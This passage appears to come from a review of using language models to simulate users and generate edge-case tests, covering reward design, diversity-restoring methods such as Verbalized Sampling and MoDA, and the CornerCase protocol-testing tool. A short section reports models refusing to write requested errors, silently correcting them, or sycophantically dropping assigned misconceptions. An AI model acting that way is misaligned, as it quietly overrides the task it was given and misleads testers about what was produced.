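A language model scores each conversation for four things: whether the behaviour occurs (*e*), whether it comes at a suitable moment (*p*), whether it sounds natural (*n*) and whether it fits the facts of the task (*c*). The reward is

(2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5.

The researchers halve the reward if the simulator merely describes the behaviour, for instance by announcing that it is impatient. They also require each flaw to be real, so a false premise must contradict a fact on record. But consistency with the task has a low weight, so a conversation with no marks for consistency and full marks for everything else would still score 0.9 out of 1.

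The larger MIMESIS model scored 94.0 for similarity to real users' behaviour on Zhu and colleagues' RealUserSim benchmark, and the smaller one scored 89.7. Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models tested, scored 80.6. Phan and colleagues also trained one agent with GPT-5.5 simulating the user and another with MIMESIS, then tested both agents with nine other simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with every simulator, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. All nine simulators were language models, so the result shows that the training carries over to unfamiliar simulators, but not necessarily to people.

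### More human or more extreme?

A simulator that behaves more like real users is not necessarily better at producing edge cases. Persona Policies aims to match real users as a group, and its coverage measure penalises personas unlike any real user. The measure adds the average distance from each real user to the nearest persona and the average distance from each persona to the nearest real user. If *D* is this sum and *d* is the average distance between real users, coverage is 1 − D / (2d), or 0 if that is negative.

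Suppose the only feature is the average length of a guest's messages, and three real guests average 2, 8 and 20 words. The average distance between two of them is 12. The table gives the coverage of three sets of personas.

| Personas' average message length | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 18, 20 and 22 words | 0.58 |
| 3, 8 and 19 words | 0.94 |
| 3, 8 and 200 words | 0 |

The first set resembles a typical wordy simulator, and the second is close to all three guests. The third includes a guest who writes 200 words at a time, and that persona alone reduces the score to zero. That persona might also be the only one that overflows a text field or makes the agent lose track of the dates.

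The right kind of simulated user depends on what the test is for. To estimate how often its booking agent will succeed with next month's guests, a team needs simulated users who resemble those guests. To find out what breaks the agent, the team should also try users who are more impatient or confused than any guest so far.

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* describes TraitBasis, a method suited to the second purpose. It finds a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as impatience or incoherence. Testers can then strengthen the trait gradually or combine it with others, without relying on how the model interprets the word "impatient". Agents' performance fell by an average of 4% to 20% when users had such traits.

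The two aims can still support each other. Chopra and colleagues tested their agents on sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused users made with this technique. The agent trained partly on human-like personas outperformed the one trained only on the default simulator by a relative 17% on retail tasks and 8% on airline and retail tasks combined.

### Refusal, silent correction and inability

A model can fail for different reasons when a tester asks it for a specific mistake. Suppose the tester asks for a booking by a guest who thinks the departure date means the last night of the stay. If this guest wants to arrive on 12 May and leave on 15 May, they would enter 14 May as the departure date.

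- **Refusal:** the model declines to write an incorrect booking.
- **Silent correction:** the model writes 15 May, which is right, and presents it as the guest's mistake.
- **Inability:** the model tries to make the mistake but makes a different one, such as 16 May.

Refusal does not seem to be the main obstacle for ordinary testing. Shim and colleagues' system generated insults and threats for its impatient users, and the research on simulated students describes models that attempt the task but do it badly. But these requests are fairly harmless, so they provide little evidence about tests that involve hate speech or dangerous instructions.

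### Silent correction in simulated students

The evidence that models silently correct errors they were asked to make comes mainly from education, where researchers use language models to play students who hold a particular misconception. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this problem a "competence paradox", in which a capable model's tendency to reason well and be helpful overrides the instruction to act as if it knows less.

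*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) shows how this happens within a single answer. Models asked to play weak mathematics students often made mistakes in their working, then corrected themselves and reached the right final answer. Simulated weak and strong students also differed less in accuracy when the description of the student came after the question in the prompt.

A model may also drop a mistake later in the conversation. According to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), simulated students abandon the misconception at any hint of correction and work out the answer properly. In a test of the guesthouse's agent, the guest with the wrong idea about departure dates might give it up as soon as the agent asked a question. The test would then not show whether the agent can explain the rule to someone who still misunderstands it.

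Telling a model to accept a false statement may have little effect. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) added false information to questions that models could otherwise answer. When explicitly told to follow the false information, the models did so 37.75% of the time, about as often as without the instruction. The paper concludes that models treat misinformation as an instruction by default, but the models usually didn't follow it even when told to.

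### Making the right mistake

Models are worse at reproducing a particular mistake than at solving the problem correctly. Ross and Andreas (2025) tested this in *Learning to Make Mistakes* with 1,857 school mathematics questions, each with four possible answers. Teachers had labelled many of the wrong answers with the misconception behind them. One question asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The correct answer is 27, but a student who thinks the range is the largest number would choose 17. Ross and Andreas gave the model a misconception and checked whether it picked the matching wrong answer.

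| Model | Solves the question | Reproduces the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

The two weaker models did only slightly better than picking one of the three wrong answers at random, which would succeed a third of the time. The stronger models did much better, which suggests that part of the problem is ability. The scores don't show how often a failing model silently corrected the mistake and how often it made a different one. Some misconceptions may also fit more than one wrong answer, in which case even a perfect simulator would score below 100%.

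Ross and Andreas's remedy, MISTAKE, lets a model create its own training examples and check them without a teacher:

1. A model proposes a wrong answer to a question, such as 17.
2. It infers a misconception that would explain the answer.
3. Starting from the misconception alone, it simulates a student and records the student's answer.
4. If that answer is again 17, the example gets more weight in training. If the simulated student gives the correct answer, the strictest version of the method discards the example.

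The check in step 4 catches both silent corrections and vague misconceptions. "Does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" is vague because it could lead to many different answers. Four rounds of training raised the Llama model's score only from 40.8% to 44.4%. The check was more useful for filtering the wrong answers written for multiple-choice tests. With GPT-4.1, it raised the share of wrong answers that matched one written by a teacher from 44.7% to 49.0% without any training.

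Models may also choose the wrong mistakes because they lack information about which ones people make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of bugs written by GPT-4 with those of real students. GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of bugs without guidance, but could produce a realistic one when given descriptions of common errors and their typical frequencies. A tester of the booking form could likewise give the model a list of past guests' mistakes and how often each occurred.

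## What do prompts, sampling settings and retraining do to restore variety?

Asking a model for several answers at once restores much of the variety that tuning removes, and retraining can restore more. Raising the temperature works less well because it makes both rare answers and nonsense more likely. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on stories, jokes and reasoning problems, so it's unclear how much they help with edge cases.

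### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature flattens a model's probabilities, which partly reverses the sharpening that tuning causes. In the earlier example, the base model gave the party sizes "2", "8" and "tw0" probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and tuning changed these to 97.4%, 2.6% and 0.011%. Part of that change came from raising each probability to the power 1.57, and sampling at a temperature of 1.57 undoes that part exactly. With no other candidates, "2" and "8" would return to about 91% and 9%. But "tw0" would reach only 0.28%, because raters had also scored it lower for being malformed, and a higher temperature weakens that penalty without removing it.

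A real model's vocabulary also has tens of thousands of other tokens. Suppose 50,000 of them make no sense as a party size, and the tuned model gives each a probability of one in a billion.

| Candidate | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.57 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 97.4% | 83.5% | 36.0% |
| "8" | 2.6% | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| "tw0" | 0.011% | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| All 50,000 others | 0.005% | 7.9% | 57.7% |

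Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes "tw0" about 34 times as likely, but more than half of all draws are then nonsense, because the probabilities of the least likely tokens grow by the largest factors and there are a great many such tokens. Some of this nonsense would count as malformed input, but a fuzzer can produce random characters with far less computation.

*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (2026) found a similar trade-off when using language models to plant faults in control-system designs for tests to catch. Across six temperatures from 0.2 to 1, higher temperatures made the faults only marginally more varied. They also raised the share of altered designs that behaved exactly like the original, to as much as 14.3%, and lowered the share that compiled, to as little as 70%.

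### Calibration as the bottleneck

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, trace this trade-off to the way models distribute probability over tokens. They define validity as the total probability of all valid answers. Their measure of diversity is

e^H / |V|,

where |V| is the number of valid answers and H is the entropy of the model's choices among them, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread. The guesthouse's form accepts eight party sizes, so a model that always writes "2" has a diversity of 1/8, and one that picks all eight equally often has a diversity of 1.

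On this account, two faults in the model's token probabilities limit diversity. The first is poor order calibration, where some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. The second is poor shape calibration, where a few valid tokens have almost all the probability and the other valid tokens are in a long tail with the invalid ones.

To study the order, the researchers took a model's ranked list of possible next tokens, had the model finish the text after each one, and had another model judge the results. They could then count the valid and invalid tokens that any cut-off in the list would keep. In a story-writing example, the share of valid tokens among those kept fell sharply near the top of the list, but valid tokens still appeared tens of thousands of places down. Larger models did only slightly better.

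Top-p and similar settings cut off this ranked list, so they must either lose valid options or admit invalid ones. The researchers compared them with a filter, applied to the first two tokens of each text, that kept only tokens already judged valid. Among outputs of acceptable validity, the average embedding distance was 0.40 with the filter, 0.33 with the best ordinary cut-off and 0.25 with no cut-off. These scores varied a lot between prompts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

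Even when a model ranks every valid token above every invalid one, the shape of its probability distribution matters, because small losses at each step multiply over a text. Suppose a text has ten steps with two valid tokens at each, and every token in the ranking is a tenth as likely as the one above it. The two valid tokens share 99% of the probability at each step, so 90% of complete texts are valid. But the model picks the first valid token ten times as often as the second, so its valid texts are only as varied as an even choice among 21 texts, out of 1,024 possible ones. Doubling the temperature raises that number to about 248, but then only 35% of texts are valid. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, when probabilities fall off this way, keeping validity high makes diversity shrink exponentially with the number of steps that offer a choice.

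They also tested tasks whose valid answers are all known. When models had to name a random US state, a cut-off that knew only how many tokens were valid at each step could achieve perfect validity and diversity. The models had therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and only the probabilities they assigned were wrong. The cut-off did less well with random digits, where the ranking was also faulty. A tester who knows all the valid values, such as party sizes from 1 to 8, can pick among them evenly with a one-line program and doesn't need a better sampling setting.

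These results show that cut-offs can't fully restore variety. They don't apply to prompts, which change the probabilities themselves.

### Verbalized Sampling

The method in *Verbalized Sampling* changes the request and leaves the settings alone:

1. Ask for *k* answers with their probabilities, for example by adding "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" to the task.
2. Optionally, ask only for answers whose probability is below a threshold, such as 0.01.
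3. Keep all the answers, or draw one of them, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
4. Repeat until there are enough answers. With *k* = 5, thirty answers take six calls.

The idea is that a model's most likely answer depends on the request. If asked for one joke about coffee, it will most likely give the same stock joke each time, but if asked for five, it will most likely list different ones. The probabilities it writes beside the jokes are generated text, not readings of its internal probabilities.

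The researchers tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers, in per cent, averaged over the models.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
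| Reasoning first, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for five answers with probabilities produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer. Asking for a list without probabilities achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. Adding the probabilities to the list raised variety by only 6% for jokes, 17% for stories and 20% for poems.

For stories, human judges saw a clearer benefit from adding probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories 2.74 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.76 when it wrote a list and 3.06 when it added probabilities. For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from writing a list.

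Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. In a test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering the threshold increased variety further. In one comparison, the method recovered 66.8% of a base model's variety.

The researchers also tested whether the extra variety was useful. They had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each kind of request, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on the problems and solutions. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three before fine-tuning, averaged 40.7% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy fell to 34.5% with problems that GPT-4.1 had written one at a time, but rose to 42.1% with problems from plain lists and 45.5% with problems from lists with probabilities. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the problems, lists with probabilities raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points over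 plain lists.

### Do the probabilities improve on a plain list?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, left Verbalized Sampling out of their main experiments because they found it similar to, or worse than, asking the model to list every possible answer. Their score, diversity coverage, adds up the quality ratings of all the distinct answers and divides the sum by the highest possible total, so repeated answers add nothing and poor ones add little.

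They tried each request both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the whole conversation. The table gives coverage after 50 answers, in per cent. The simple questions, unlike the open ones, have a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week.

| Request | Simple, Llama 8B | Simple, GPT-4o | Open, Llama 8B | Open, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
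| List, in the user's message | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| List with probabilities, in the user's message | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| List, in the system prompt | 72.0 | 68.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Adding probabilities lowered coverage in three of the four cases when the request was in the user's message, but raised coverage or made no difference when it was in the system prompt. Verbalized Sampling is therefore no better than the best list request, but this result depends partly on where the request was placed. For GPT-4o, moving the list request from the user's message to the system prompt reduced coverage more than adding probabilities did.

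Both papers found that asking for a list produces much more variety than asking for one answer at a time. They disagree only about whether adding probabilities to the list helps. *Verbalized Sampling* asked for five answers per call and measured how different they were, without counting quality in the same score. Liu and colleagues asked for as many answers as possible and counted only the ones that were both distinct and good. A list with probabilities could do better on the first measure and worse on the second if its answers differed more but more of them were weak.

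Asking for a list can also lower the quality of the answers. On requests from real users, Liu and colleagues found that asking for all the answers at once raised the average number of distinct answers in 50 from 13.7 to 27.8, but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Later answers in a list tended to be worse than earlier ones. On another set of requests, the answers were about a third as long. Short lists may be a reasonable compromise, and *Verbalized Sampling* keeps *k* small because quality drops when *k* is large.

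In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, no single model gave the best set of answers to every request. Choosing the best of 18 models for each request in hindsight would have achieved 33.0% coverage, compared with 23.8% for the best single model. A program trained to pick a model in advance reached 26.3%, which was about a quarter of the way from 23.8% to 33.0%.

### Can prompts repair the loss on their own?

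Karouzos and colleagues doubted that changes made when a model is used can restore variety on their own. Springer and colleagues provide better evidence for this view. They tried two prompts meant to increase variety in Qwen and Llama models. One asked the model to brainstorm ideas before writing a story, and the other asked for several different stories in the same conversation. Variety rose, especially with the second prompt, but stayed below that of the base models.

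This agrees with *Verbalized Sampling*, in which the method reached 66.8% of the base model's variety. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retested the method in *PRISM*, using two tuned models on two story-writing tasks. It produced 1.4 to 1.9 times as much variety as ordinary sampling, and the stories also received higher quality ratings. They did not test a plain list. These results contradict the claim that prompts can't help, but no prompt in these studies restored all of the lost variety.

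### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

Springer and colleagues' remedy starts before tuning. Their method, annotation-anchored training, separates the choice of what to write about, which tuning narrows, from the choice of how to write it, which tuning should improve:

1. During pre-training, another model labels each passage with short tags for its topic, location, characters and similar features. The new model learns to write the tags and then the passage.
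2. During fine-tuning, each example answer has tags too, but training ignores the model's predictions of them. The model learns how to answer given the tags, while its habits in choosing tags stay mostly as they were.
3. When someone uses the model, it first writes tags and then an answer that fits them.

In one example, the model wrote the tags "LOCATION:Baghdad" and "ENTITY:Mir Hussein", then began a story with a character of that name. A conventionally tuned model began a story about a young girl named Alice, whose heart was as vast as the ocean.

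The researchers measured the entropy of features such as setting and genre across many stories. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 in the base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method, which therefore recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in ordinary fine-tuning. It recovered 73% at 0.6 billion parameters and 56% at 1 billion. Its average accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of that of ordinary fine-tuning.

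The method needs both tagged pre-training and tags written at the time of use. At 1 billion parameters, entropy was 7.67 with the full method, 7.06 without tagged pre-training and 6.48 when the model answered without writing tags first. A prompt therefore cannot add the method to an existing model, so it is useful mainly to developers who train models from scratch.

### Fine-tuning towards a target spread

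More variety is not always better. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with a chosen target, such as the people who answered a survey. They calculate each one's match rate, the probability that two independent answers are the same, and divide the model's rate by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than the target (mode collapse), and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied (over-dispersed).

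Suppose 60% of the guesthouse's bookings are for 2 people, 30% for 4 and 10% for 8. Two random bookings then match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A model that generates these sizes 90%, 9% and 1% of the time has a match probability of 0.82 and a ratio of 0.82/0.46 = 1.8. A model that generates each size equally often has a ratio of 0.72, so it is over-dispersed.

In the comparison of programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and the two over-dispersed models were both from the Qwen family. Raising the temperature would probably have moved them further from the target. The comparison includes only programs that Python could parse, which left 986 of 2,647 problems for one of the four models before fine-tuning.

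On the surveys, fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers brought every model's typical ratio within 10% of the human level. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move the ratio further from that level. One Qwen model started near the human level on a US survey and reached a ratio of 2.22 early in fine-tuning before recovering.

The researchers also prove that the gap between the two match probabilities is at most √KL, where KL is the divergence of the model from the target. With a divergence of 0.01, the probabilities differ by at most 0.1. But a small gap does not guarantee a small divergence. In the guesthouse example, a model that wrote "8" 60% of the time, "4" 30% and "2" 10% would have a perfect ratio of 1, but its bookings would look nothing like the real ones.

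### Rewarding answers that differ

Reinforcement learning often narrows a model's output, but developers can add a reward for variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA, which gives one model six numbered roles through instructions such as "You are role 3". The roles have no descriptions. In each round of training, the model answers the same request once in each role, and each answer earns a reward with three parts:

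- The quality reward comes from a separate scoring model. It is positive if the answer's score is above a threshold, which depends on how the original model's answers to the same request scored.
- The diversity reward is the answer's distance from the most similar of the other five answers. An answer receives it only if its quality score reaches the threshold.
- Penalties apply to answers that are too long, in the wrong language or badly formatted.

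Because the reward depends on the distance to the nearest answer, two near-duplicates each get little, however unusual the other four answers are. After training, a user can include the role numbers to get varied answers or omit them to get a single ordinary one.

On a set of open-ended requests with the reasoning trace turned off, training with MoDA raised the embedding distance between Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.13 to 0.48. The strongest competing method reached 0.27. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model named 40 different shades and the original named 18. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks also rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, although two of the seven account for most of the gain.

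With the reasoning trace turned on, the distance between answers to the same request reached 0.91, close to the value of 1 for unrelated texts. Answers to the same request should share a subject, so some of this variety may come from answers that were off topic. Quality also fell from 4.9 to 3.4 on another set of open-ended requests.

MoDA can also replace one repeated pattern with another. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The trained model gave six different titles, but four contained "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

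Training with only the diversity reward produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used the roles. The method therefore needs the quality threshold.

### Varied examples and random noise

Xu and colleagues' PRISM, unrelated to the set of contested prompts of the same name, changes fine-tuning in two ways. The first is to choose varied training examples. Several models write candidate answers to each request, and a program builds a small set from them, each time adding the answer with the most features the set doesn't yet contain, such as new kinds of story or new program structures.

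The second change adds small random numbers, or noise, to the model's internal representation of the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation, both in training and in use. During training, the same request appears with different answers and different noise, and the researchers argue that the model learns to treat the noise as a signal for which answer to give.

PRISM's stories received higher quality ratings than those from every other method tested, with both models and on both story-writing tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B on one task, quality rose from 36.1 to 51.0 out of 100, and variety rose from 30.2 to 41.4. Verbalized Sampling scored slightly higher on variety (42.1) but lower on quality (42.3). On a 30-problem mathematics competition from 2024, PRISM also solved 7 problems within 64 attempts each, compared with 3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

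The varied examples seem to matter more for variety than the noise does. On the same story-writing task, ordinary fine-tuning gave a variety score of 30.9. Fine-tuning on the varied examples without noise raised this to 40.1, and adding the noise raised it only to 41.4. The noise had a larger effect on quality, which rose from 41.8 to 51.0.

Xu and colleagues' explanation of the noise has a gap. They state that a model can commit to different answers under different noise without increasing its average training loss. But training draws the noise independently of the answer, so the noise carries no information about which answer comes next. If a request has two equally common answers, a model that ignores the noise and gives each answer 50% has an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses the noise to favour one answer by 90% to 10% favours the wrong one half the time, and its average loss is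 1.20. Training should therefore discourage the behaviour the paper describes. The measured improvement may be real, but it needs a different explanation.

### What do these remedies do for edge cases?

None of these experiments measured whether more varied output finds more software faults, and several of the remedies discourage malformed input. MoDA withholds its diversity reward from malformed answers, PRISM trains only on answers judged correct, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues count every invalid output as a failure. These choices are sensible for stories and mathematics, but a scoring model that applied them to a party size of "tw0" would reject the input that a tester wanted. To use these methods for testing, developers would have to score each output by its value as a test.

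Annotation-anchored training would still allow such inputs, but it aims to keep them as common as they were in the base model. If one booking in a hundred was malformed before tuning, about one in a hundred should be malformed afterwards. The tags might be more useful if testers wrote them by hand. For example, a tag for a malformed date could make the model produce one every time, though Springer and colleagues did not test such tags.

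Fine-tuning towards a target does not in itself favour ordinary inputs or edge cases, because the developer chooses the target. If the target were a set of past guests' bookings, the model would learn to write mostly ordinary bookings, whereas with a set of inputs that had caused failures it would learn to write quite different ones, even if both sets were equally varied.

The probability threshold in Verbalized Sampling comes closest of the prompts to a request for unusual input. Asking for five bookings that each have a probability below 1% might produce a party of 8 or a stay over a leap day. It might never produce a departure before the arrival, because such a booking is impossible rather than rare. The method also made simulated people more likely to resist or change their minds in conversations about donating to charity, which could help in testing a booking agent. The researchers compared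 those conversations with human ones but did not use them to look for faults.

Producing more tests also doesn't guarantee finding more faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) compared the number of tests in model-written suites with the share of planted faults they caught. In one analysis, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.10, although earlier research had found a strong positive correlation. A larger suite isn't necessarily more varied, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from variety. But it suggests that testers should count the faults that additional inputs expose, not just the inputs.

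These remedies are likely to be most useful when the request specifies the kind of edge case. If a tester asks for twenty bookings that the form should reject, each for a different reason, the bookings vary in the kind of mistake they contain.

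## How can written rules be turned into boundary and invalid inputs?

A language model can turn written rules into tests by picking out each rule and writing inputs just inside and just outside its limits. Picking out the rules first helps with long specifications, because a model that reads a whole document and writes tests in one go produces only a few. The model can also write a program that generates the inputs. This helps when inputs are very long, need an exact length or contain raw bytes, because a model has trouble writing these directly in its reply.

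### From a specification to tests

*CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies the first approach to internet protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. Protocols suit this approach because their rules are written in public documents called RFCs, and because several independent programs usually implement each protocol.

The tester supplies the RFC, a description of what a test can contain, and a script that runs a test on each implementation. The description is in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The tool, also called CornerCase, then works as follows, with GPT-5 as the model:

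1. A program splits the RFC into its numbered sections.
2. The model reads one section at a time and copies out, word for word, each sentence that restricts the input. It skips rules that the tests cannot exercise, such as a limit on how often to send a message when the tests have no control over timing.
3. If a copied sentence refers to another section, a program adds the text of that section.
4. The model receives five rules at a time and writes several tests for each. Some barely satisfy the rule and others barely break it. For a number from 0 to 255, the values could be −1, 0, 1, 254, 255 and 256.
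5. The tester's script runs every test on every implementation.
6. A program compares the responses and records an anomaly if any two implementations disagree.

The model then rates how likely each anomaly is to be a real bug, and people check the most promising ones before reporting them.

The small batches in step 4 help with variety, because the model repeated itself and covered the rules poorly when given too many in one request. Copying sentences exactly in step 2 lets a tester trace any anomaly back to one sentence of the RFC. A program could also catch invented rules by searching the RFC for each copied sentence, although the paper describes no such check.

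### The "postmaster" rule

SMTP is the protocol for sending email. A client greets the server with the command EHLO, names the sender with MAIL FROM and each recipient with RCPT TO, and sends the message after DATA. Addresses need a full domain, such as example.com, but *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the SMTP standard, makes an exception for the recipient "postmaster". A client may write it without a domain, and the server must accept it.

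CornerCase produced these tests from that rule, each sent after a valid EHLO and MAIL FROM:

| Command | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `RCPT TO:<postmaster>` | Accept | The exception applies |
| `RCPT TO:<postmaste>` | Reject | One letter short of the reserved name |
| `RCPT TO:<postmaster@>` | Reject | An @ sign with no domain after it |

In the tool's format for SMTP, the second test might look like this:

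```json
{
  "constraint": "(the rule, word for word)",
  "tag": "C11_negative",
  "prev_command_seq": ["EHLO client.example.com",
                       "MAIL FROM:<ada@example.com>"],
  "command": "RCPT TO:<postmaste>",
  "expected_response": "550"
}
```

The tag combines the number of the rule with the side of the limit that the test is on.

The two near misses do not follow from the postmaster sentence alone, because it only requires servers to accept something. `<postmaste>` is invalid because a general rule a few lines earlier in the same section bans names without a domain. In step 4, the model receives the copied rules and any sections they refer to, but not the surrounding text, so it must have learned that rule in training or happen to receive it in the same batch.

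Singha and colleagues state that servers must reject both near misses. However, the standard forbids names like `<postmaste>` in any SMTP exchange without specifying how a server should respond to one. It does require the server to reply with error 503 if RCPT TO arrives before any MAIL FROM, so sending the valid `RCPT TO:<postmaster>` too early gives a test with a clearer expected result than misspelling the name.

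### Rules about order and combinations

CornerCase covers more kinds of rule than ordinary boundary-value analysis, which deals mostly with numbers and ranges. The paper lists eight kinds, shown here with rules the guesthouse might have.

| Kind of rule | Guesthouse rule | Input that barely breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A party has 1 to 8 people | 9 people |
| Size | A name has at most 50 characters | A name of 51 characters |
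| Format | Dates look like "12 May 2027" | "12 May 27" |
| Dependency | Departure is later than arrival | Both on 12 May |
| Presence | A booking with a child needs the child's age | A child with no age |
| Enumeration | Guests pay by card or bank transfer | Payment by cheque |
| Order and state | Guests cannot change a cancelled booking | A change just after cancelling |
| Meaning across fields | One guest's stays cannot overlap | A second stay that starts on the last night of the first |

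The dependency, order and cross-field rules produce contradictory inputs. In the last row, for example, each date and each stay is acceptable on its own, but the two stays cannot both go ahead.

A rule about command order led CornerCase to a bug in Mailpit, a mail server for testing. After a client has named a recipient, it has to send the message or abandon it before starting another. CornerCase put individually valid commands in an invalid order by sending a second MAIL FROM at that point, and Mailpit accepted it. Most of the other servers rejected the command or closed the connection.

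A cross-field rule exposed a bug in GoBGP, an implementation of BGP, the protocol large networks use to share routes to addresses. Each network has a number, and a route lists the numbers of the networks it passes through. A router must reject a route that already contains its own network's number, because traffic would go round in a loop. The same applies to the number of a confederation, a group of networks that appears as one network from outside. GoBGP accepted a route that contained its own confederation's number. A simple format check could not have caught this bug, because detecting it requires comparing the route with the router's own settings.

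CornerCase misses rules that a specification implies but never states. Singha and colleagues open their paper with two famous attacks that they place in this group. In Heartbleed, a message's declared length exceeds its actual length. A "Christmas tree" packet sets conflicting flags, such as those for opening and closing a connection. Both are contradictory inputs, so CornerCase cannot yet be relied on to produce the kind of test that motivated it. It also processes only one RFC at a time and tests only single messages or short sequences.

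### What the tests found

The researchers tested 38 implementations of five protocols: SMTP, BGP, HTTP (which web browsers use to request pages), DNS (which turns names into addresses) and QUIC (a newer protocol for carrying web traffic). CornerCase extracted 645 rules, wrote 2,026 tests and recorded 1,059 anomalies. The researchers filed 42 bug reports. Developers have acknowledged 26 of them and fixed 18 of those.

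One of the fixed bugs was in the web server h2o. When a client requested a path containing a null byte (a character with the value zero, written as `%00`), h2o redirected the client to effectively the same path, which could start a loop. Another server, Caddy, reported an internal error for the same request. The most common type of bug was missing validation, where a program accepts input that the specification requires it to reject. For example, the mail server aiosmtpd accepted `RCPT TO:Postmaster` without the angle brackets that the standard requires.

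The 1,059 anomalies represent fewer bugs, because several anomalies can come from one bug and others reflect settings or choices that the specification leaves open. SMTP produced half of all the anomalies but only 8 of the 42 reports.

The number of anomalies also depends on how much detail the tests record. The SMTP tests compare three-digit reply codes, which can differ even when two servers both reject a bad command, and 83% of these tests produced an anomaly. The QUIC tests record only whether a connection attempt succeeded, and 5% of them produced an anomaly, even though they covered 15 implementations and the SMTP tests covered five.

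Comparing implementations also does not reveal mistakes that they all share. The SMTP and HTTP tests include an expected response, but step 6 does not use it. Checking against it could reveal shared mistakes, but it would also raise false alarms whenever the model's expected response was wrong. A tester with only one implementation, such as the guesthouse's form, would have to rely on expected responses anyway.

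The researchers also argue that fuzzers are unlikely to produce these tests. That is plausible for rules like the one about confederations, but they did not test this by running a fuzzer on the same programs.

### Better tests, or just more of them?

Singha and colleagues removed some steps and reran the tool to see which ones mattered. The table compares a single prompt containing the whole RFC, prompts that cover one section at a time without extracting rules first, and the full method. Each cell gives the number of anomalies and tests.

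| Protocol | Single prompt | Section by section | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMTP | 20 of 25 | 124 of 234 | 526 of 630 |
| DNS | 11 of 20 | 71 of 168 | 156 of 213 |
| BGP | 2 of 12 | 45 of 68 | 64 of 98 |
| HTTP | 13 of 27 | 131 of 437 | 297 of 757 |
| QUIC | 0 of 20 | 8 of 230 | 16 of 328 |

Splitting the RFC into sections raised the number of anomalies from 13 to 131 for HTTP and from 2 to 45 for BGP. But it also produced many more tests. For HTTP, tests increased 16-fold and anomalies 10-fold, so the share of tests that found an anomaly fell from 48% to 30%. Across all five protocols, that share was 44% with a single prompt, 33% with sections and 52% with the full method.

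Most of the gain therefore came from writing more tests, not from each test being more likely to find something. The additional tests are still useful because they cover rules that a single prompt missed. When the researchers kept rule extraction but gave the model the whole RFC at once, it extracted only 28 rules for HTTP, compared with 239 when it read section by section. A fairer baseline would repeat the single prompt until the model had written as many tests as it did with the full method. The repeated prompts might mostly produce the same tests, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

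For SMTP, extracting the rules seemed to improve the quality of the tests as well as increase their number. The full method wrote 2.7 times as many tests as the section-by-section version but found 4.2 times as many anomalies (526 compared with 124).

The paper's headline figure is up to 22 times as many anomalies as a single prompt. This matches the BGP result for splitting alone (45 divided by 2), whereas the full method found 32 times as many. Neither ratio is reliable, because the single prompt found only two anomalies. If it had found one more, the 32 would have dropped to 21.

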